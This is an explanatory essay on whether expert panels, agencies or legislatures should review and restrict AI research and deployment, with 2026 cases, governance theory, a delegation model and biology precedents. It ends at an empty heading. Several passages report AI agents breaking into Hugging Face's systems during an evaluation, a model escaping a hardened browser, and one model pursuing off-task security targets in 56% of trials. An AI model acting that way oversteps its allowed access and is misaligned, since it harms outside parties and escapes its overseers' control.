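# Expert Panels or Legislatures: Who Should Review and Restrict AI Research and Deployment

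## What review and restriction involve, and who can carry them out

Reviewing artificial intelligence (AI) means examining a research project or a finished model for the harm it could cause. Restricting it means limiting the work or its use, from setting conditions on who may use a model to banning its development. Governments have long done both for medicines, aircraft and experiments on human subjects. The arrangements for AI are recent and differ from country to country. Expert panels and elected legislatures both have strong claims to run them, since panels can interpret the technical evidence and legislatures make law and answer to voters. Government agencies fall between the two and do much of the daily work.

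In the summer of 2026, one such decision fell to OpenAI alone, which was testing an unreleased model called Astra. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cybersecurity abilities in the model. The term comes from its Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in 2023 to settle in advance what the company would do as its models grew stronger. As *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended real systems without human guidance. It also counts if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only the goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls, and said it would have government agencies and safety organisations test the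 model.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, a finding it published in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests led by outside or in-house experts, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying machine. The company also concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release, with the most advanced cyber functions open at first only to a small group of testers. OpenAI had thus written the threshold, run the evaluation, designed the safeguards and judged them adequate. On the government's role, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

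Two months earlier the government had made the decision itself. On the evening of 12 June Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls lasted eighteen days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

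### Five separate tasks

Who should examine Astra and who may stop it are separate questions. The work divides into five tasks, and a body that is good at one may be poor at another.

Someone has to decide how likely and how severe a harm people should accept in exchange for the benefits. Test results inform that decision but don't settle it. Anthropic conceded that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, but argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. It added that applying that standard would require the whole industry to stop releasing new models. Part of the dispute was factual, since Anthropic held that other public models could find the same minor flaws. The rest was about how many successful jailbreaks to tolerate, and better testing would not have resolved that disagreement.

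Somebody must also decide what the rule covers. The administration briefed companies in August on a voluntary framework for testing models before release but, according to Axios, did not define "state of the art" models or sufficient national risk. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not made the document public in September. A developer in that position can't tell whether the framework covers its next model.

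Examining a case is the most technical of the five. It takes access to the model, computing power and people who can tell a real attack from a lucky one. For example, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, switched off the models' cyber safeguards and had them attack it. Both succeeded. The institute can publish such a finding, but it has no power to keep a model off the market.

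Making a decision binding is therefore a separate task. The June letter bound Anthropic because it came from a department that can require a licence. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government only asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A company can also commit itself to a restriction, but it can later withdraw that commitment. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. It reasoned that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

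Rules and decisions need revising too, because models change and examiners make mistakes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the June controls after his department reassessed the risk, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. This quick reversal was good if the original order was an error. But it covered only two products and set no general rule for later developers to follow. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach "volatile".

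### Panels, legislatures and agencies

An expert panel is a group of people chosen for their specialised knowledge to judge a project, a model or a body of evidence. A panel's most important feature is whether its findings are binding. An advisory panel reports to another body, which can accept or reject its advice, while a deciding panel issues binding approvals and refusals. For example, most federally funded research on human subjects at American universities cannot begin until an institutional review board approves it.

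A legislature is an elected body that makes law, such as the US Congress, a state legislature or the European Parliament. It can forbid, fund, tax and punish. It can also delegate a decision, which means handing it to someone else within limits the legislature writes down. It usually delegates to an agency, an executive body that applies the law and often writes the detailed rules under it. Agencies employ their own experts, so they can both examine a case and bind the parties.

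Most working systems mix these bodies, as the June order shows. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* identified its most likely basis as an export-control statute that Congress passed in 2018. The statute lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activity that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor shipments to China. So Congress supplied the power eight years in advance, and the department decided that it covered a language model, judged the danger, issued the order and later withdrew it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the extension of export controls to models, and to access to them, unprecedented. Congress had not debated this use of the power, and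 the public never saw the letter.

A reviewer can be less independent than its title suggests. The Commerce Department's centre for testing models, CAISI, is nominally an independent division. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Private auditors raise a similar problem. Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, but the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. An auditor hired on those terms is close to an advisory panel that works for the company it examines.

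As of December 2026, the three largest jurisdictions use different forms of review and restriction. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. A June executive order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a safety accord that six companies signed. The European Union has a binding statute, the AI Act, under which a Scientific Panel of independent experts can alert the regulator to dangerous models. China requires developers to register many public AI services with the state and relies on ethics committees inside institutions to review research.

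### Restricting research and restricting deployment

Restrictions on deployment limit who may use a finished model and for what, while restrictions on research limit what people may investigate, train or build. Each has a corresponding form of review. Pre-release review examines a finished model before the public gets it, and research review examines a proposed project before it begins or receives funding.

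Deployment is much easier to regulate than research because a deployed product has a name and a provider with an address, and the provider can turn it off, as Anthropic did in June. Research is hard to define, because one training run may serve both drug discovery and burglary, and the people running it often learn what the model can do only by testing the result. It is also hard to observe, since there are no customers to complain and the records stay inside the laboratory. Limiting it is hard too, because staff keep what they have learned after a regulator stops an experiment, and nobody can recall a published method. A clumsy limit would also restrict defensive work, because people who study how models attack networks need models that can attack networks.

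The events of 2026 show that leaving research unrestricted can allow harm before anything is released. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI accordingly treats unauthorised action by a model as a danger in internal development as well as in public use. It paused some training of its most capable models for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring, and did not restart one large run until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted another reason for the pause: the company's framework had committed it to stopping development once a model reached the Critical level.

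OpenAI later recreated the situation in a test that placed tempting security targets around a very hard task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56% of trials without its production safeguards, while Astra did so in none. The result is encouraging, though OpenAI wrote the test and also wanted to release Astra. A rule that took effect only at release would not have covered the break-in or the two-week pause.

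Even a law that covers models can fit such events badly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that European lawmakers defined a "serious incident" for AI systems, meaning products in use, and did not adapt the definition when they added rules for the underlying models. The definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A test that escapes from a laboratory into another company's servers does not fit easily into these categories.

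The border between research and deployment is also not very firm. The June order was an export control meant to regulate access, but because it named Anthropic's foreign employees, it also determined for eighteen days which of the company's staff could work with its newest models.

### How the question entered writing on AI

The argument over who should control AI research predates all of these models. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment", which meant abandoning technologies that could lead to machines beyond human control. McGinnis (2010), a law professor, examined that proposal in *Accelerating AI* and concluded that no statute or treaty could carry it out.

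McGinnis's argument begins with rivalry between states. Because AI brings military advantage, a country that gave it up would only increase the incentive for worse governments to pursue it. A treaty would need verification, which he thought would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A bomb depends on relatively few technologies and large industrial facilities, whereas strong AI has many possible routes, some still undiscovered, and people can do the research "in a garage". For the same reason, he doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents. Scientists who wanted to obey would also struggle, because they cannot foresee which discoveries will advance the field.

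McGinnis instead wanted the government to fund safety research on "friendly" AI, which would not turn its autonomy against people. He thought officials knew too little to write requirements for such a system, or even to define what would win a prize. So he proposed panels of computer and cognitive scientists, modeled on those of the National Institutes of Health, the American funder of medical research. The panels would choose projects that both advanced AI and included suitable safeguards, with a small budget at first.

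Yampolskiy and Fox (2014, cited elsewhere as 2012) made the case for restriction in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. They started from the limits that societies already accept on experiments with people and animals, and observed that university review boards had managed to regulate research practice despite "limited formal enforcement power". They argued that AI research should have similar boards. A team of AI experts trained in the ethical questions would classify each proposal. Narrow AI, such as software for sorting mail or checking spelling, would go ahead. Anything that might lead to artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability or more, would face measures ranging from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban. Safety research would be encouraged, provided its risks were proportionate to its benefits.

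Yampolskiy and Fox do not say who would appoint the boards or impose the restrictions, so their proposal does not explain how an expert's classification would become a binding order. Their sorting test is also less useful now that every frontier model is general-purpose. It would place nearly all leading work in the restricted category without settling the hard choice between supervision and a ban. It would also pass a specialised program that did nothing except find and exploit software flaws, because that program would count as narrow.

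McGinnis's objection has also held up only in part. *Regulation and AI Risk*, LessWrong's short overview of the early debate, answers his point about garage research with Scherer's argument in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* that AI research had become easier to regulate because large corporations and governments had become prominent in it. Scherer has turned out to be right about frontier models. Training them takes data centres that few organisations can afford, and in September 2026 the White House could gather the major American developers in one building. McGinnis's point about garage research still holds for new algorithms and for modifying models that anyone can download. His argument about rivalry is as strong as ever, and Anthropic relied on a version of it when it dropped its promise to pause. The LessWrong overview also cites a related worry from Kaushal and Nolan,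 who wrote in 2015 that rules would give a head start to whichever project was willing to evade them.

Both proposals rely on expert panels to tell promising projects from dangerous ones, but they differ on what should happen when a panel rejects a project. Under McGinnis's proposal, the applicant loses a grant, which is a mild sanction, and even milder now that private companies pay for the largest models. Under Yampolskiy and Fox's proposal, the applicant may have to stop the work, and a panel's scientific standing alone does not give it the authority to order that.

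## How much to leave to experts

Yampolskiy and Fox proposed review boards, and a legislature could give such boards the power to stop a project. It would have to decide how much power to give them. It could ask a board for advice and make the decision itself, let the board decide, or let the board decide within limits.

### The case for each side

The first argument for relying on experts is that they know more than legislators. Few legislators could tell whether a model that broke out of a browser did so by skill or by luck, and most have no time to learn. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws on American administrative law to observe that Congress often creates an agency because it cannot follow developments in a field, and that Congress would have to "entirely reconstruct itself" to do the agencies' work.

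Panels also offer continuity. Their members can follow a subject for years and remember which tests failed to predict trouble, while a legislature's membership and priorities shift with elections. Lawmakers also have to write general rules for models that do not exist yet, whereas a panel can judge each model individually and, for example, allow only hospital researchers to use it.

The case for legislatures starts with consent. Most people who would suffer from a dangerous model had no part in building it and never agreed to the risk. The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk makes this argument about science in general. Societies accept limits on research that endangers its participants, but limits on research whose findings could endanger everyone else are far more controversial. In *Politics and expertise* (2022), Pamuk calls this distinction morally arbitrary and argues that those who bear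 the risk must have a say. In an Undark interview, *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), Pamuk says decisions about very high-risk research should be made "collectively, or at least by authorized political representatives".

Legislators can also claim authority over value choices, such as how many successful jailbreaks to tolerate to keep a product useful. A security engineer's training gives no special insight into that tradeoff. Voters can remove legislators who choose badly, whereas a panel member may stay on despite years of mistakes.

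A legislature provides less consent than this suggests, because voters choose a member on dozens of issues at once and hardly any member will lose a seat over one clause about model testing. Still, a legislature provides more consent than a panel does on its own.

### Facts for the experts, values for the legislators

One compromise is to let experts settle the facts and elected members decide questions of value. The scientist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a "science court", an idea discussed in the science debates of the 1970s, in which disagreeing scientists would argue their cases and get a ruling on the facts before the debate about values began. Pamuk thinks this division fails because nobody can settle the science without knowing what the answer will be used for.

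Pamuk's best example comes from the first months of Covid-19. The early disease models from Imperial College and from IHME, an American health institute, counted total deaths over a short period. They left out the economic and social effects of lockdowns, such as missed childhood vaccinations and domestic violence, and did not compare harm across groups of people. Governments that relied on these models got accurate answers to a question someone else had already narrowed, so politicians could not weigh those other harms against the deaths.

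Jasanoff and Simmet (2020) argue in *No Funeral Bells* that values enter public facts in several ways. People choose which realities matter for politics, and therefore which facts count as important. The methods that produce facts for governments also embody earlier value judgments.

Model testing also requires judgments that no experiment can settle. OpenAI had to decide that a model able to break into well-defended systems unaided would count as Critical, but one that only helped thousands of unskilled criminals would not. Examiners then have to decide how much evidence they need to declare a model dangerous. Requiring little will hold back some harmless models, while requiring a lot will let some dangerous ones through, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse.

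People also fight over where the line between science and policy falls. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and government, has studied expert advisers to American regulators for decades. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she concludes that this line does not exist in advance and that people draw it while giving advice. She describes scientists, officials and interest groups in rule-making all labelling questions "science" or "policy" to claim the right to answer them. A company does the same when it calls its release decision a technical finding, as does a senator who calls that decision political.

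An ethicist on the panel can clarify a choice between safety and access, but has no more right than anyone else to make it for the country. Jasanoff (2011), in *Constitutional Moments in Governing Science and Technology*, describes a long American trend of delegating value debates to professional ethicists, and considers this a way of privatising those debates.

Astra's escape from a browser is still a matter of fact. The division between facts and values still works as a rough guide if legislators make the value choices they can foresee: which harms count, whose safety matters, and which kind of mistake is worse. They can then require the panel to state the assumptions it had to make for itself. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff suggests four things to examine when knowledge is uncertain: how people have framed the problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and who loses, and how to learn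 from experience. The Covid models would have done badly on the first three.

### Knowing best and having the right to decide

Even if a panel got both the facts and the values right, the philosopher David Estlund would deny that this gave it authority. A person may know best what others should do and still have no right to make them do it. Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy." For example, a doctor who is right about a patient's diet has no right to enforce it.

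Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses Estlund's objection alongside several related ones. Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Robert Dahl opposed "guardianship", or rule by those who know best, on the practical grounds that no identifiable group has shown the knowledge and virtue it would need. Hélène Landemore goes further and disputes that experts know best, arguing that a varied group deliberating together can outperform individual experts. Her argument is the weakest of these when applied to AI testing, because most members of a varied group would be unable to interpret the evidence.

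Joseph Raz's account of authority can justify deferring to experts. He argues that an authority is legitimate if people who follow it do better at what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. A panel on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, would start without a record and build one slowly, because the public seldom learns what a rejected model would have done if the panel had approved it.

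Estlund's objection is strongest against experts who appoint themselves. A panel that a legislature created and can abolish gets its right to decide from the people who elected the legislature. According to Rost, such delegation works because the delegating body can monitor the experts, assess their performance and take the power back. A legislature without the staff to follow its panel's work can't take the power back in practice, even if the law allows it.

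Legislators can monitor an expert panel without redoing its technical work. As Caputo explains, American courts often cannot judge whether an agency reached the right answer, but they can check whether it gave its real reasons, considered the whole record and took comments from the people affected. The same duties would suit a panel on AI. Checking that the panel met them would catch carelessness or dishonesty more reliably than it would catch a careful panel's mistakes.

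Good procedure does not replace a public mandate, though. Meta's Oversight Board is a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions on what users may post. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that the board's reasoned opinions can justify how Meta uses its power over speech, but not why Meta should have that power. The same objection applies to a developer's in-house safety board. Abiri also asks for reasons that the public can follow and a real chance to challenge a decision. Elected government can fail this test too, as the Commerce Department did with its unexplained letter to Anthropic.

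### A model of advice and delegation

A legislature gives up some control when it lets experts decide, but if it keeps the decision and only takes their advice, it loses information, because experts who want a particular result will shade their advice. Economists have a standard model for comparing these two losses. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models what a biased adviser can credibly communicate, and *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares relying on such advice with delegating the decision.

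In the simplest version, the right policy is a number between 0 and 1. For an AI model, 0 could mean release without conditions and 1 a complete ban. The legislature considers every value equally likely to be right. The panel knows the right number but wants a policy that is stricter by a fixed amount, b, and both sides know this. (If the panel wanted a laxer policy, the arithmetic would be the same in reverse.) The legislature's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the right one, so a miss of 0.2 produces four times the loss of a miss of 0.1.

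A legislature acting alone does best by choosing the middle, 0.5. Its error then ranges from 0 to 0.5, and its average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

A panel that makes the decision itself picks the policy it prefers. That policy always differs from the legislature's ideal by b, which gives a loss of b². If b is 0.1, the loss is 0.010, about an eighth of the loss from guessing.

The outcome is harder to work out when the panel only advises. If the legislature believed every report, the panel would report a number 0.1 too high and get exactly what it wanted. The legislature knows this and would subtract 0.1, so the panel would add more, and precise numbers would soon mean nothing. Sobel and Crawford proved that only coarse messages remain credible. In effect, the panel reports a range that contains the right number, and the legislature, knowing nothing more, picks the middle.

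With b at 0.1, the panel can credibly send two messages, "low" when the right number is between 0 and 0.3 and "high" when it is between 0.3 and 1. The legislature responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. When the right number is exactly 0.3, the panel wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so either message suits it equally. Below 0.3 it prefers 0.15 and above 0.3 it prefers 0.65, so it has no reason to lie.

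The same balancing at every boundary makes each range wider than the one below it by 4b. When b is 0.1, three ranges would not fit, because the second would be 0.4 wider than the first and the third 0.8 wider than the first, and those differences alone add up to more than 1. With N messages, the legislature's loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if all the ranges were equally wide, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal widths. For two messages, the terms are 0.021 and 0.010, which total 0.031.

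The loss from advice is therefore about three times the loss from delegation in this case. In this version of the model, delegation does better whenever direct advice carries any information, not only when b is 0.1. With two messages, the second term of the formula is exactly b², which equals the entire loss from delegation, and the first term adds to it. With more messages, the second term alone is larger than b². The gap is proportionally widest when the two sides nearly agree. At b = 0.01, the panel can send seven messages, and the loss is 0.0033 with advice and 0.0001 with delegation.

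Large disagreements reverse the result. Once b reaches 0.25, the panel's advice can no longer distinguish even two ranges, so it carries no information. Delegation still beats guessing until b is about 0.289, where b² equals 1/12. At b = 0.3, the loss is 0.090 if the panel decides and 0.083 if the legislature decides alone. Dessein concludes more generally that delegation is preferable as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the uncertainty of the body that delegates.

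### Limits, vetoes and mistakes

So far the legislature has had to hand over everything or nothing. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) found that the best binding arrangement for the legislature is to let the panel choose freely up to a ceiling of 1 − b, where b is the amount by which the panel would overshoot the right number. If b is 0.3, the ceiling is 0.7. When the right number is below 0.4, the panel still gets its way and overshoots by 0.3. Above 0.4, the ceiling holds the policy at 0.7, which is closer to the right number on average than the panel's own choice would be.

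The loss under this rule is b² − 4b³/3. At b = 0.3 that is 0.054, well below the loss from either full delegation or acting alone. With the ceiling, the legislature benefits from the panel's knowledge as long as b is below 0.5. In *Optimal Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) showed that a permitted range of this kind is the best form of delegation in a broader set of cases, provided the two sides' preferences are close enough, and applied the result to the design of legislative rules.

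Goltsman and colleagues also studied a neutral go-between who hears the panel in private and makes a recommendation that the legislature may ignore. The go-between helps by adding noise, because a panel that cannot be sure how its report will affect the outcome gains less from exaggerating and so reveals more. When b is 0.3, this reduces the loss to 0.070, although direct advice would be useless. A parliament seems unlikely to hire someone to add noise to its scientific advice, but the result shows that how advice reaches the legislature can matter as well as the adviser's bias.

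| Arrangement | Loss at b = 0.01 | Loss at b = 0.1 | Loss at b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Legislature after direct advice | 0.0033 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Legislature after advice through a go-between | 0.0033 | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| Panel without limits | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Panel under a ceiling of 1 − b | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.054 |

Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the body that delegates worse off, unless its conflict with the delegate is extreme. This favours setting limits in advance over vetoing the panel's decisions case by case, even though a veto sounds gentler. The finding depends on the legislature having no knowledge of its own. If legislators knew enough to stop real blunders, a veto would be worth more.

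Real experts make mistakes as well as having preferences. Suppose the panel's estimates miss the truth by a typical amount s, without leaning either way. The expected loss from letting the panel decide is then b² + s². If b is 0.1, the panel's typical error would have to reach about 0.27 before the legislature did as well by guessing the middle. That guess has a typical error of 0.29, so the panel would have to be almost as ignorant as the legislature. Such errors are also not a good reason to demote a panel from deciding to advising, because a legislature that follows the advice acts on the same mistaken estimate.

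Other changes do favour advice. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) lists cases in which Dessein's result can fail. The expert may see only one of two things that matter, or the legislature may have information of its own. Both seem likely for AI. A panel can measure what a model does to a hardened network but may know very little about how much disruption the public would accept, which elected members hear about from constituents.

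Giving experts the power to decide can also change what they choose to study. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) analysis, an expert with that power learns whatever identifies its own favourite policy. An expert who has to persuade someone else may do better to gather evidence useful to both, because the listener will discount anything narrower. In the cases they identify, advice works better than delegation. An advisory panel might therefore run tests that a panel with the power to decide would skip.

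When the question is a plain yes or no, asking experts for advice can have the same result as letting them decide. Sørensen's *Accept or Reject* studies a biased agent who recommends whether to approve a project. If the person deciding has no independent information, an informative recommendation leads to the same outcome as handing over the decision. The agent recommends some poor projects along with enough good ones to make approval worthwhile, and a more biased agent gets more poor projects approved. A legislature that asks a panel only whether to release a model therefore gains little by calling the panel advisory. It would learn more by asking about conditions, such as who may use the model and with what safeguards.

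Two assumptions are especially doubtful for AI. The first is squared losses, which count a policy that is too strict as being as bad as one that is equally too lax, even though a harmful release may be impossible to undo. The second is that the legislature knows b, the panel's bias. Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, so the size and even the direction of that bias depend on who sits on the panel. The losses are also measured against what the legislature wants, not what the public wants. If lobbying, for instance, has moved legislators away from the public, a panel that disagrees with them may be closer to what voters want.

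### What people do when they hold the authority

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested a version of this choice on 466 people at the University of Amsterdam, in two waves starting in 2014. Each "manager" had to select one of three projects, but only a "worker" knew the circumstances that determined which was best. Both wanted the same project in three of the four possible circumstances, and their interests were opposed in the fourth. The researchers set the chance of conflict at 25%, 40% or 60%. Managers could hear from the worker and then decide for themselves, or rule out some projects and let the worker choose from the rest.

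Managers kept the decision rather than delegating it in 63% of choices when conflict was least likely and in 71% when it was most likely, a difference too small to establish a trend. The likelihood of conflict had a clearer effect on the limits they set. When managers had to delegate, they let the worker choose from an average of 2.6 projects at the lowest risk of conflict and 1.7 at the highest.

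Workers mostly told the truth when interests matched. When interests clashed, they admitted it or declined to advise only 2% to 12% of the time. Their messages still carried more information than the simplest predictions allowed, especially where conflict was likely. But at a 60% chance of conflict, managers who took advice and managers who delegated both earned less on average than they would have by picking the same project every time without listening. The middle level of conflict was the only one at which managers earned significantly more by keeping the decision than by delegating it.

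The second wave included rounds in which managers could not set limits. In those rounds, delegation fell from 35% to 15% of choices at the middle level of conflict and from 29% to 6% at the highest. (The 35% figure includes people from both waves.) Participants were playing for about twenty-five euros, with no voters to answer to and no catastrophe to fear, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much any parliament would delegate. But the same pattern is plausible among legislators, who may delegate more when they can rule out the outcomes they fear most.

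### Citizens as a third source of consent

An alternative to expert panels and legislatures is a citizens' assembly or jury, in which ordinary people chosen by lot can hear evidence at length and give a judgment. In Pamuk's revised science court, scientists on two sides of a policy question defend their views and question each other in public, and a randomly selected jury chooses between the two positions. The jurors bring their own political beliefs, which Kantrowitz's version tried to keep out.

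Pamuk objects that ordinary advisory committees argue in private and then present a united front. In early 2020, American health officials uniformly told the public that masks did not help. Scientists were debating the evidence among themselves, but the public did not hear the other side, and Pamuk thinks this made people distrust the new advice when officials reversed it in April. Unlike a consensus statement, an open argument would have shown the public how uncertain the first advice was and where scientists agreed.

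Undark's interviewer raised two objections, and Pamuk accepted both as real. The first was that people who watch scientists disagree may decide that scientists know nothing. Pamuk replied that a false show of certainty damages trust more once it collapses. The second was that jurors who cannot tell a virus from a bacterium will struggle to judge a policy on infectious disease. Pamuk replied that jurors need to understand how science works but don't need a doctorate.

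Some of the best evidence that an AI model is dangerous consists of working attacks, which nobody should demonstrate in an open hearing, and much of the rest belongs to the company whose model is under review. A jury would therefore be better placed to judge a general question, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for wide access, than whether a particular model is too dangerous. Its verdict would be only a policy proposal, which an elected body would still have to make law.

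## What happened when biology faced the same choice

Biologists have argued since the early 1970s about who may stop an experiment. American scientists themselves set the first limits on gene splicing, and a committee at their main funder reviewed individual cases. In Britain, a committee proposed a limit on embryo research and Parliament made it law. For research that makes pathogens more dangerous, American officials have relied mostly on conditions on federal funding.

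### Gene splicing

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, joins DNA from different species and puts the result into a living cell. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into E. coli, a bacterium found in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Other researchers worried that the altered bacteria might infect laboratory workers, and Berg did not insert the DNA into the bacteria.

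In 1973 scientists at a conference voted to take the question to the National Academy of Sciences. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the academy appointed an expert panel, which advised scientists to postpone certain experiments until someone could assess the risk. The panel also called for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and an international meeting. The panel had no legal power, but laboratories around the world observed the pause from 1974 until the meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

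About 140 people attended Asilomar, mostly biologists, with some lawyers and physicians. They matched the strictness of containment to the estimated risk and ruled out a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee worked on detailed guidelines, which the NIH issued in June 1976. According to a history of the guidelines by Talbot, an NIH official, they set a level of "physical containment" for each type of experiment, which covered the laboratory and its equipment, and a level of "biological containment", which meant using weakened organisms that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

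Experts had now set the limits and were reviewing the cases, but only researchers with NIH funding had to comply. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to look for ways to apply the guidelines to every laboratory. Members of Congress then proposed national laws but were too divided to pass one. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes how the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, feared both a maze of local restrictions and an inflexible national law. He wanted guidelines that scientists would follow out of professional duty and fear of losing their grants.

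Some local governments did not wait for Congress. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments, the city council halted such work in the summer of 1976 and appointed a review board of residents. The members included a nurse, a doctor and a structural engineer, but nobody who did gene splicing. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides, and in January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's. The next month the council passed an ordinance that covered laboratories in the city whether or not they had NIH money. The board's work is some evidence for Pamuk's view that people without technical training can judge a scientific dispute, although its members started from safety rules that experts had written.

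The NIH soon loosened the national rules. New laboratory results suggested the risks were smaller than many had feared, and the first major revision took effect in January 1979, two and a half years after the original guidelines. The NIH also enlarged its committee to bring in a wider range of views. Successive revisions exempted most experiments, and by about 1982 the NIH had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. If Congress had passed a statute in 1977, the stricter rules might have stayed in force much longer, because Congress would have had to agree a second time to relax them.

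Case-by-case review lasted longer for gene therapy, which alters patients' genes. In 1980 an American investigator carried out the first gene transfer experiments on people, in Italy and Israel. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014), the investigator was censured afterward for misleading regulators and lost access to NIH funding.

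By 1996, some gene therapy trials needed approval only from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had statutory authority. In a notice in the Federal Register (1996), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed abolishing its own committee and leaving all such approvals to the FDA. The committee survived as an adviser, and the NIH ended its review of individual trials in 2019.

### Embryo research in Britain

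In 1982 the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on fertility treatment and embryo research. Its members came from science, medicine, law, social work and theology, and three of them opposed any research on embryos. In 1984 the majority proposed allowing licensed research for up to fourteen days after fertilisation. Around that time a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins.

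Biology did not determine the exact length of the Warnock committee's 14-day limit on embryo research. BioEdge quotes Warnock's later admission that the committee could have chosen a slightly different number. She defended the choice by saying that a workable law needed a fixed limit.

Parliament took six years to act on the proposal and for a time seemed likely to reject it. In 1985 a large majority of MPs supported a bill that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 instead permitted research for up to fourteen days, or until the primitive streak appeared if that came sooner. The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to license each project, and it made unlicensed research a crime regardless of who paid for it.

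This is close to the arrangement in which legislators make the value choices they can foresee and specialists apply them. Warnock's own committee split on the moral question of whether a fifteen-day-old embryo deserves protection, so its vote alone could hardly have settled the matter for the country. Parliament could settle it without then having to judge every laboratory's application.

The fourteen-day limit barely restricted researchers at first. BioEdge's *UK scientists to push for 28-day limit on cultivation of embryos* points out that scientists could hardly keep an embryo alive for more than a few days. They can now keep embryos alive past the limit, and many want to study what happens next, partly to understand pregnancy loss and congenital disorders.

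The HFEA has no power to change the fourteen-day limit, so it has recommended that the government change the law. It considered the views of people who oppose all embryo research and of others who want more work on the first fourteen days before any extension, but concluded that, on balance, the case for extending the limit was stronger. British law still forbids experiments that scientists know how to do and that the regulator would like to allow. PoliticsHome published a complaint that Parliament had updated the Act only once in thirty-five years. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule for human embryo research* describes a four-phase project intended to inform reform.

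That is a real cost, but a limit that the regulator could change at will might not have won enough votes in 1990. Sophia McCully of King's College London, who favours extending the limit, credits it with protecting valuable research against considerable opposition.

### Making pathogens more dangerous

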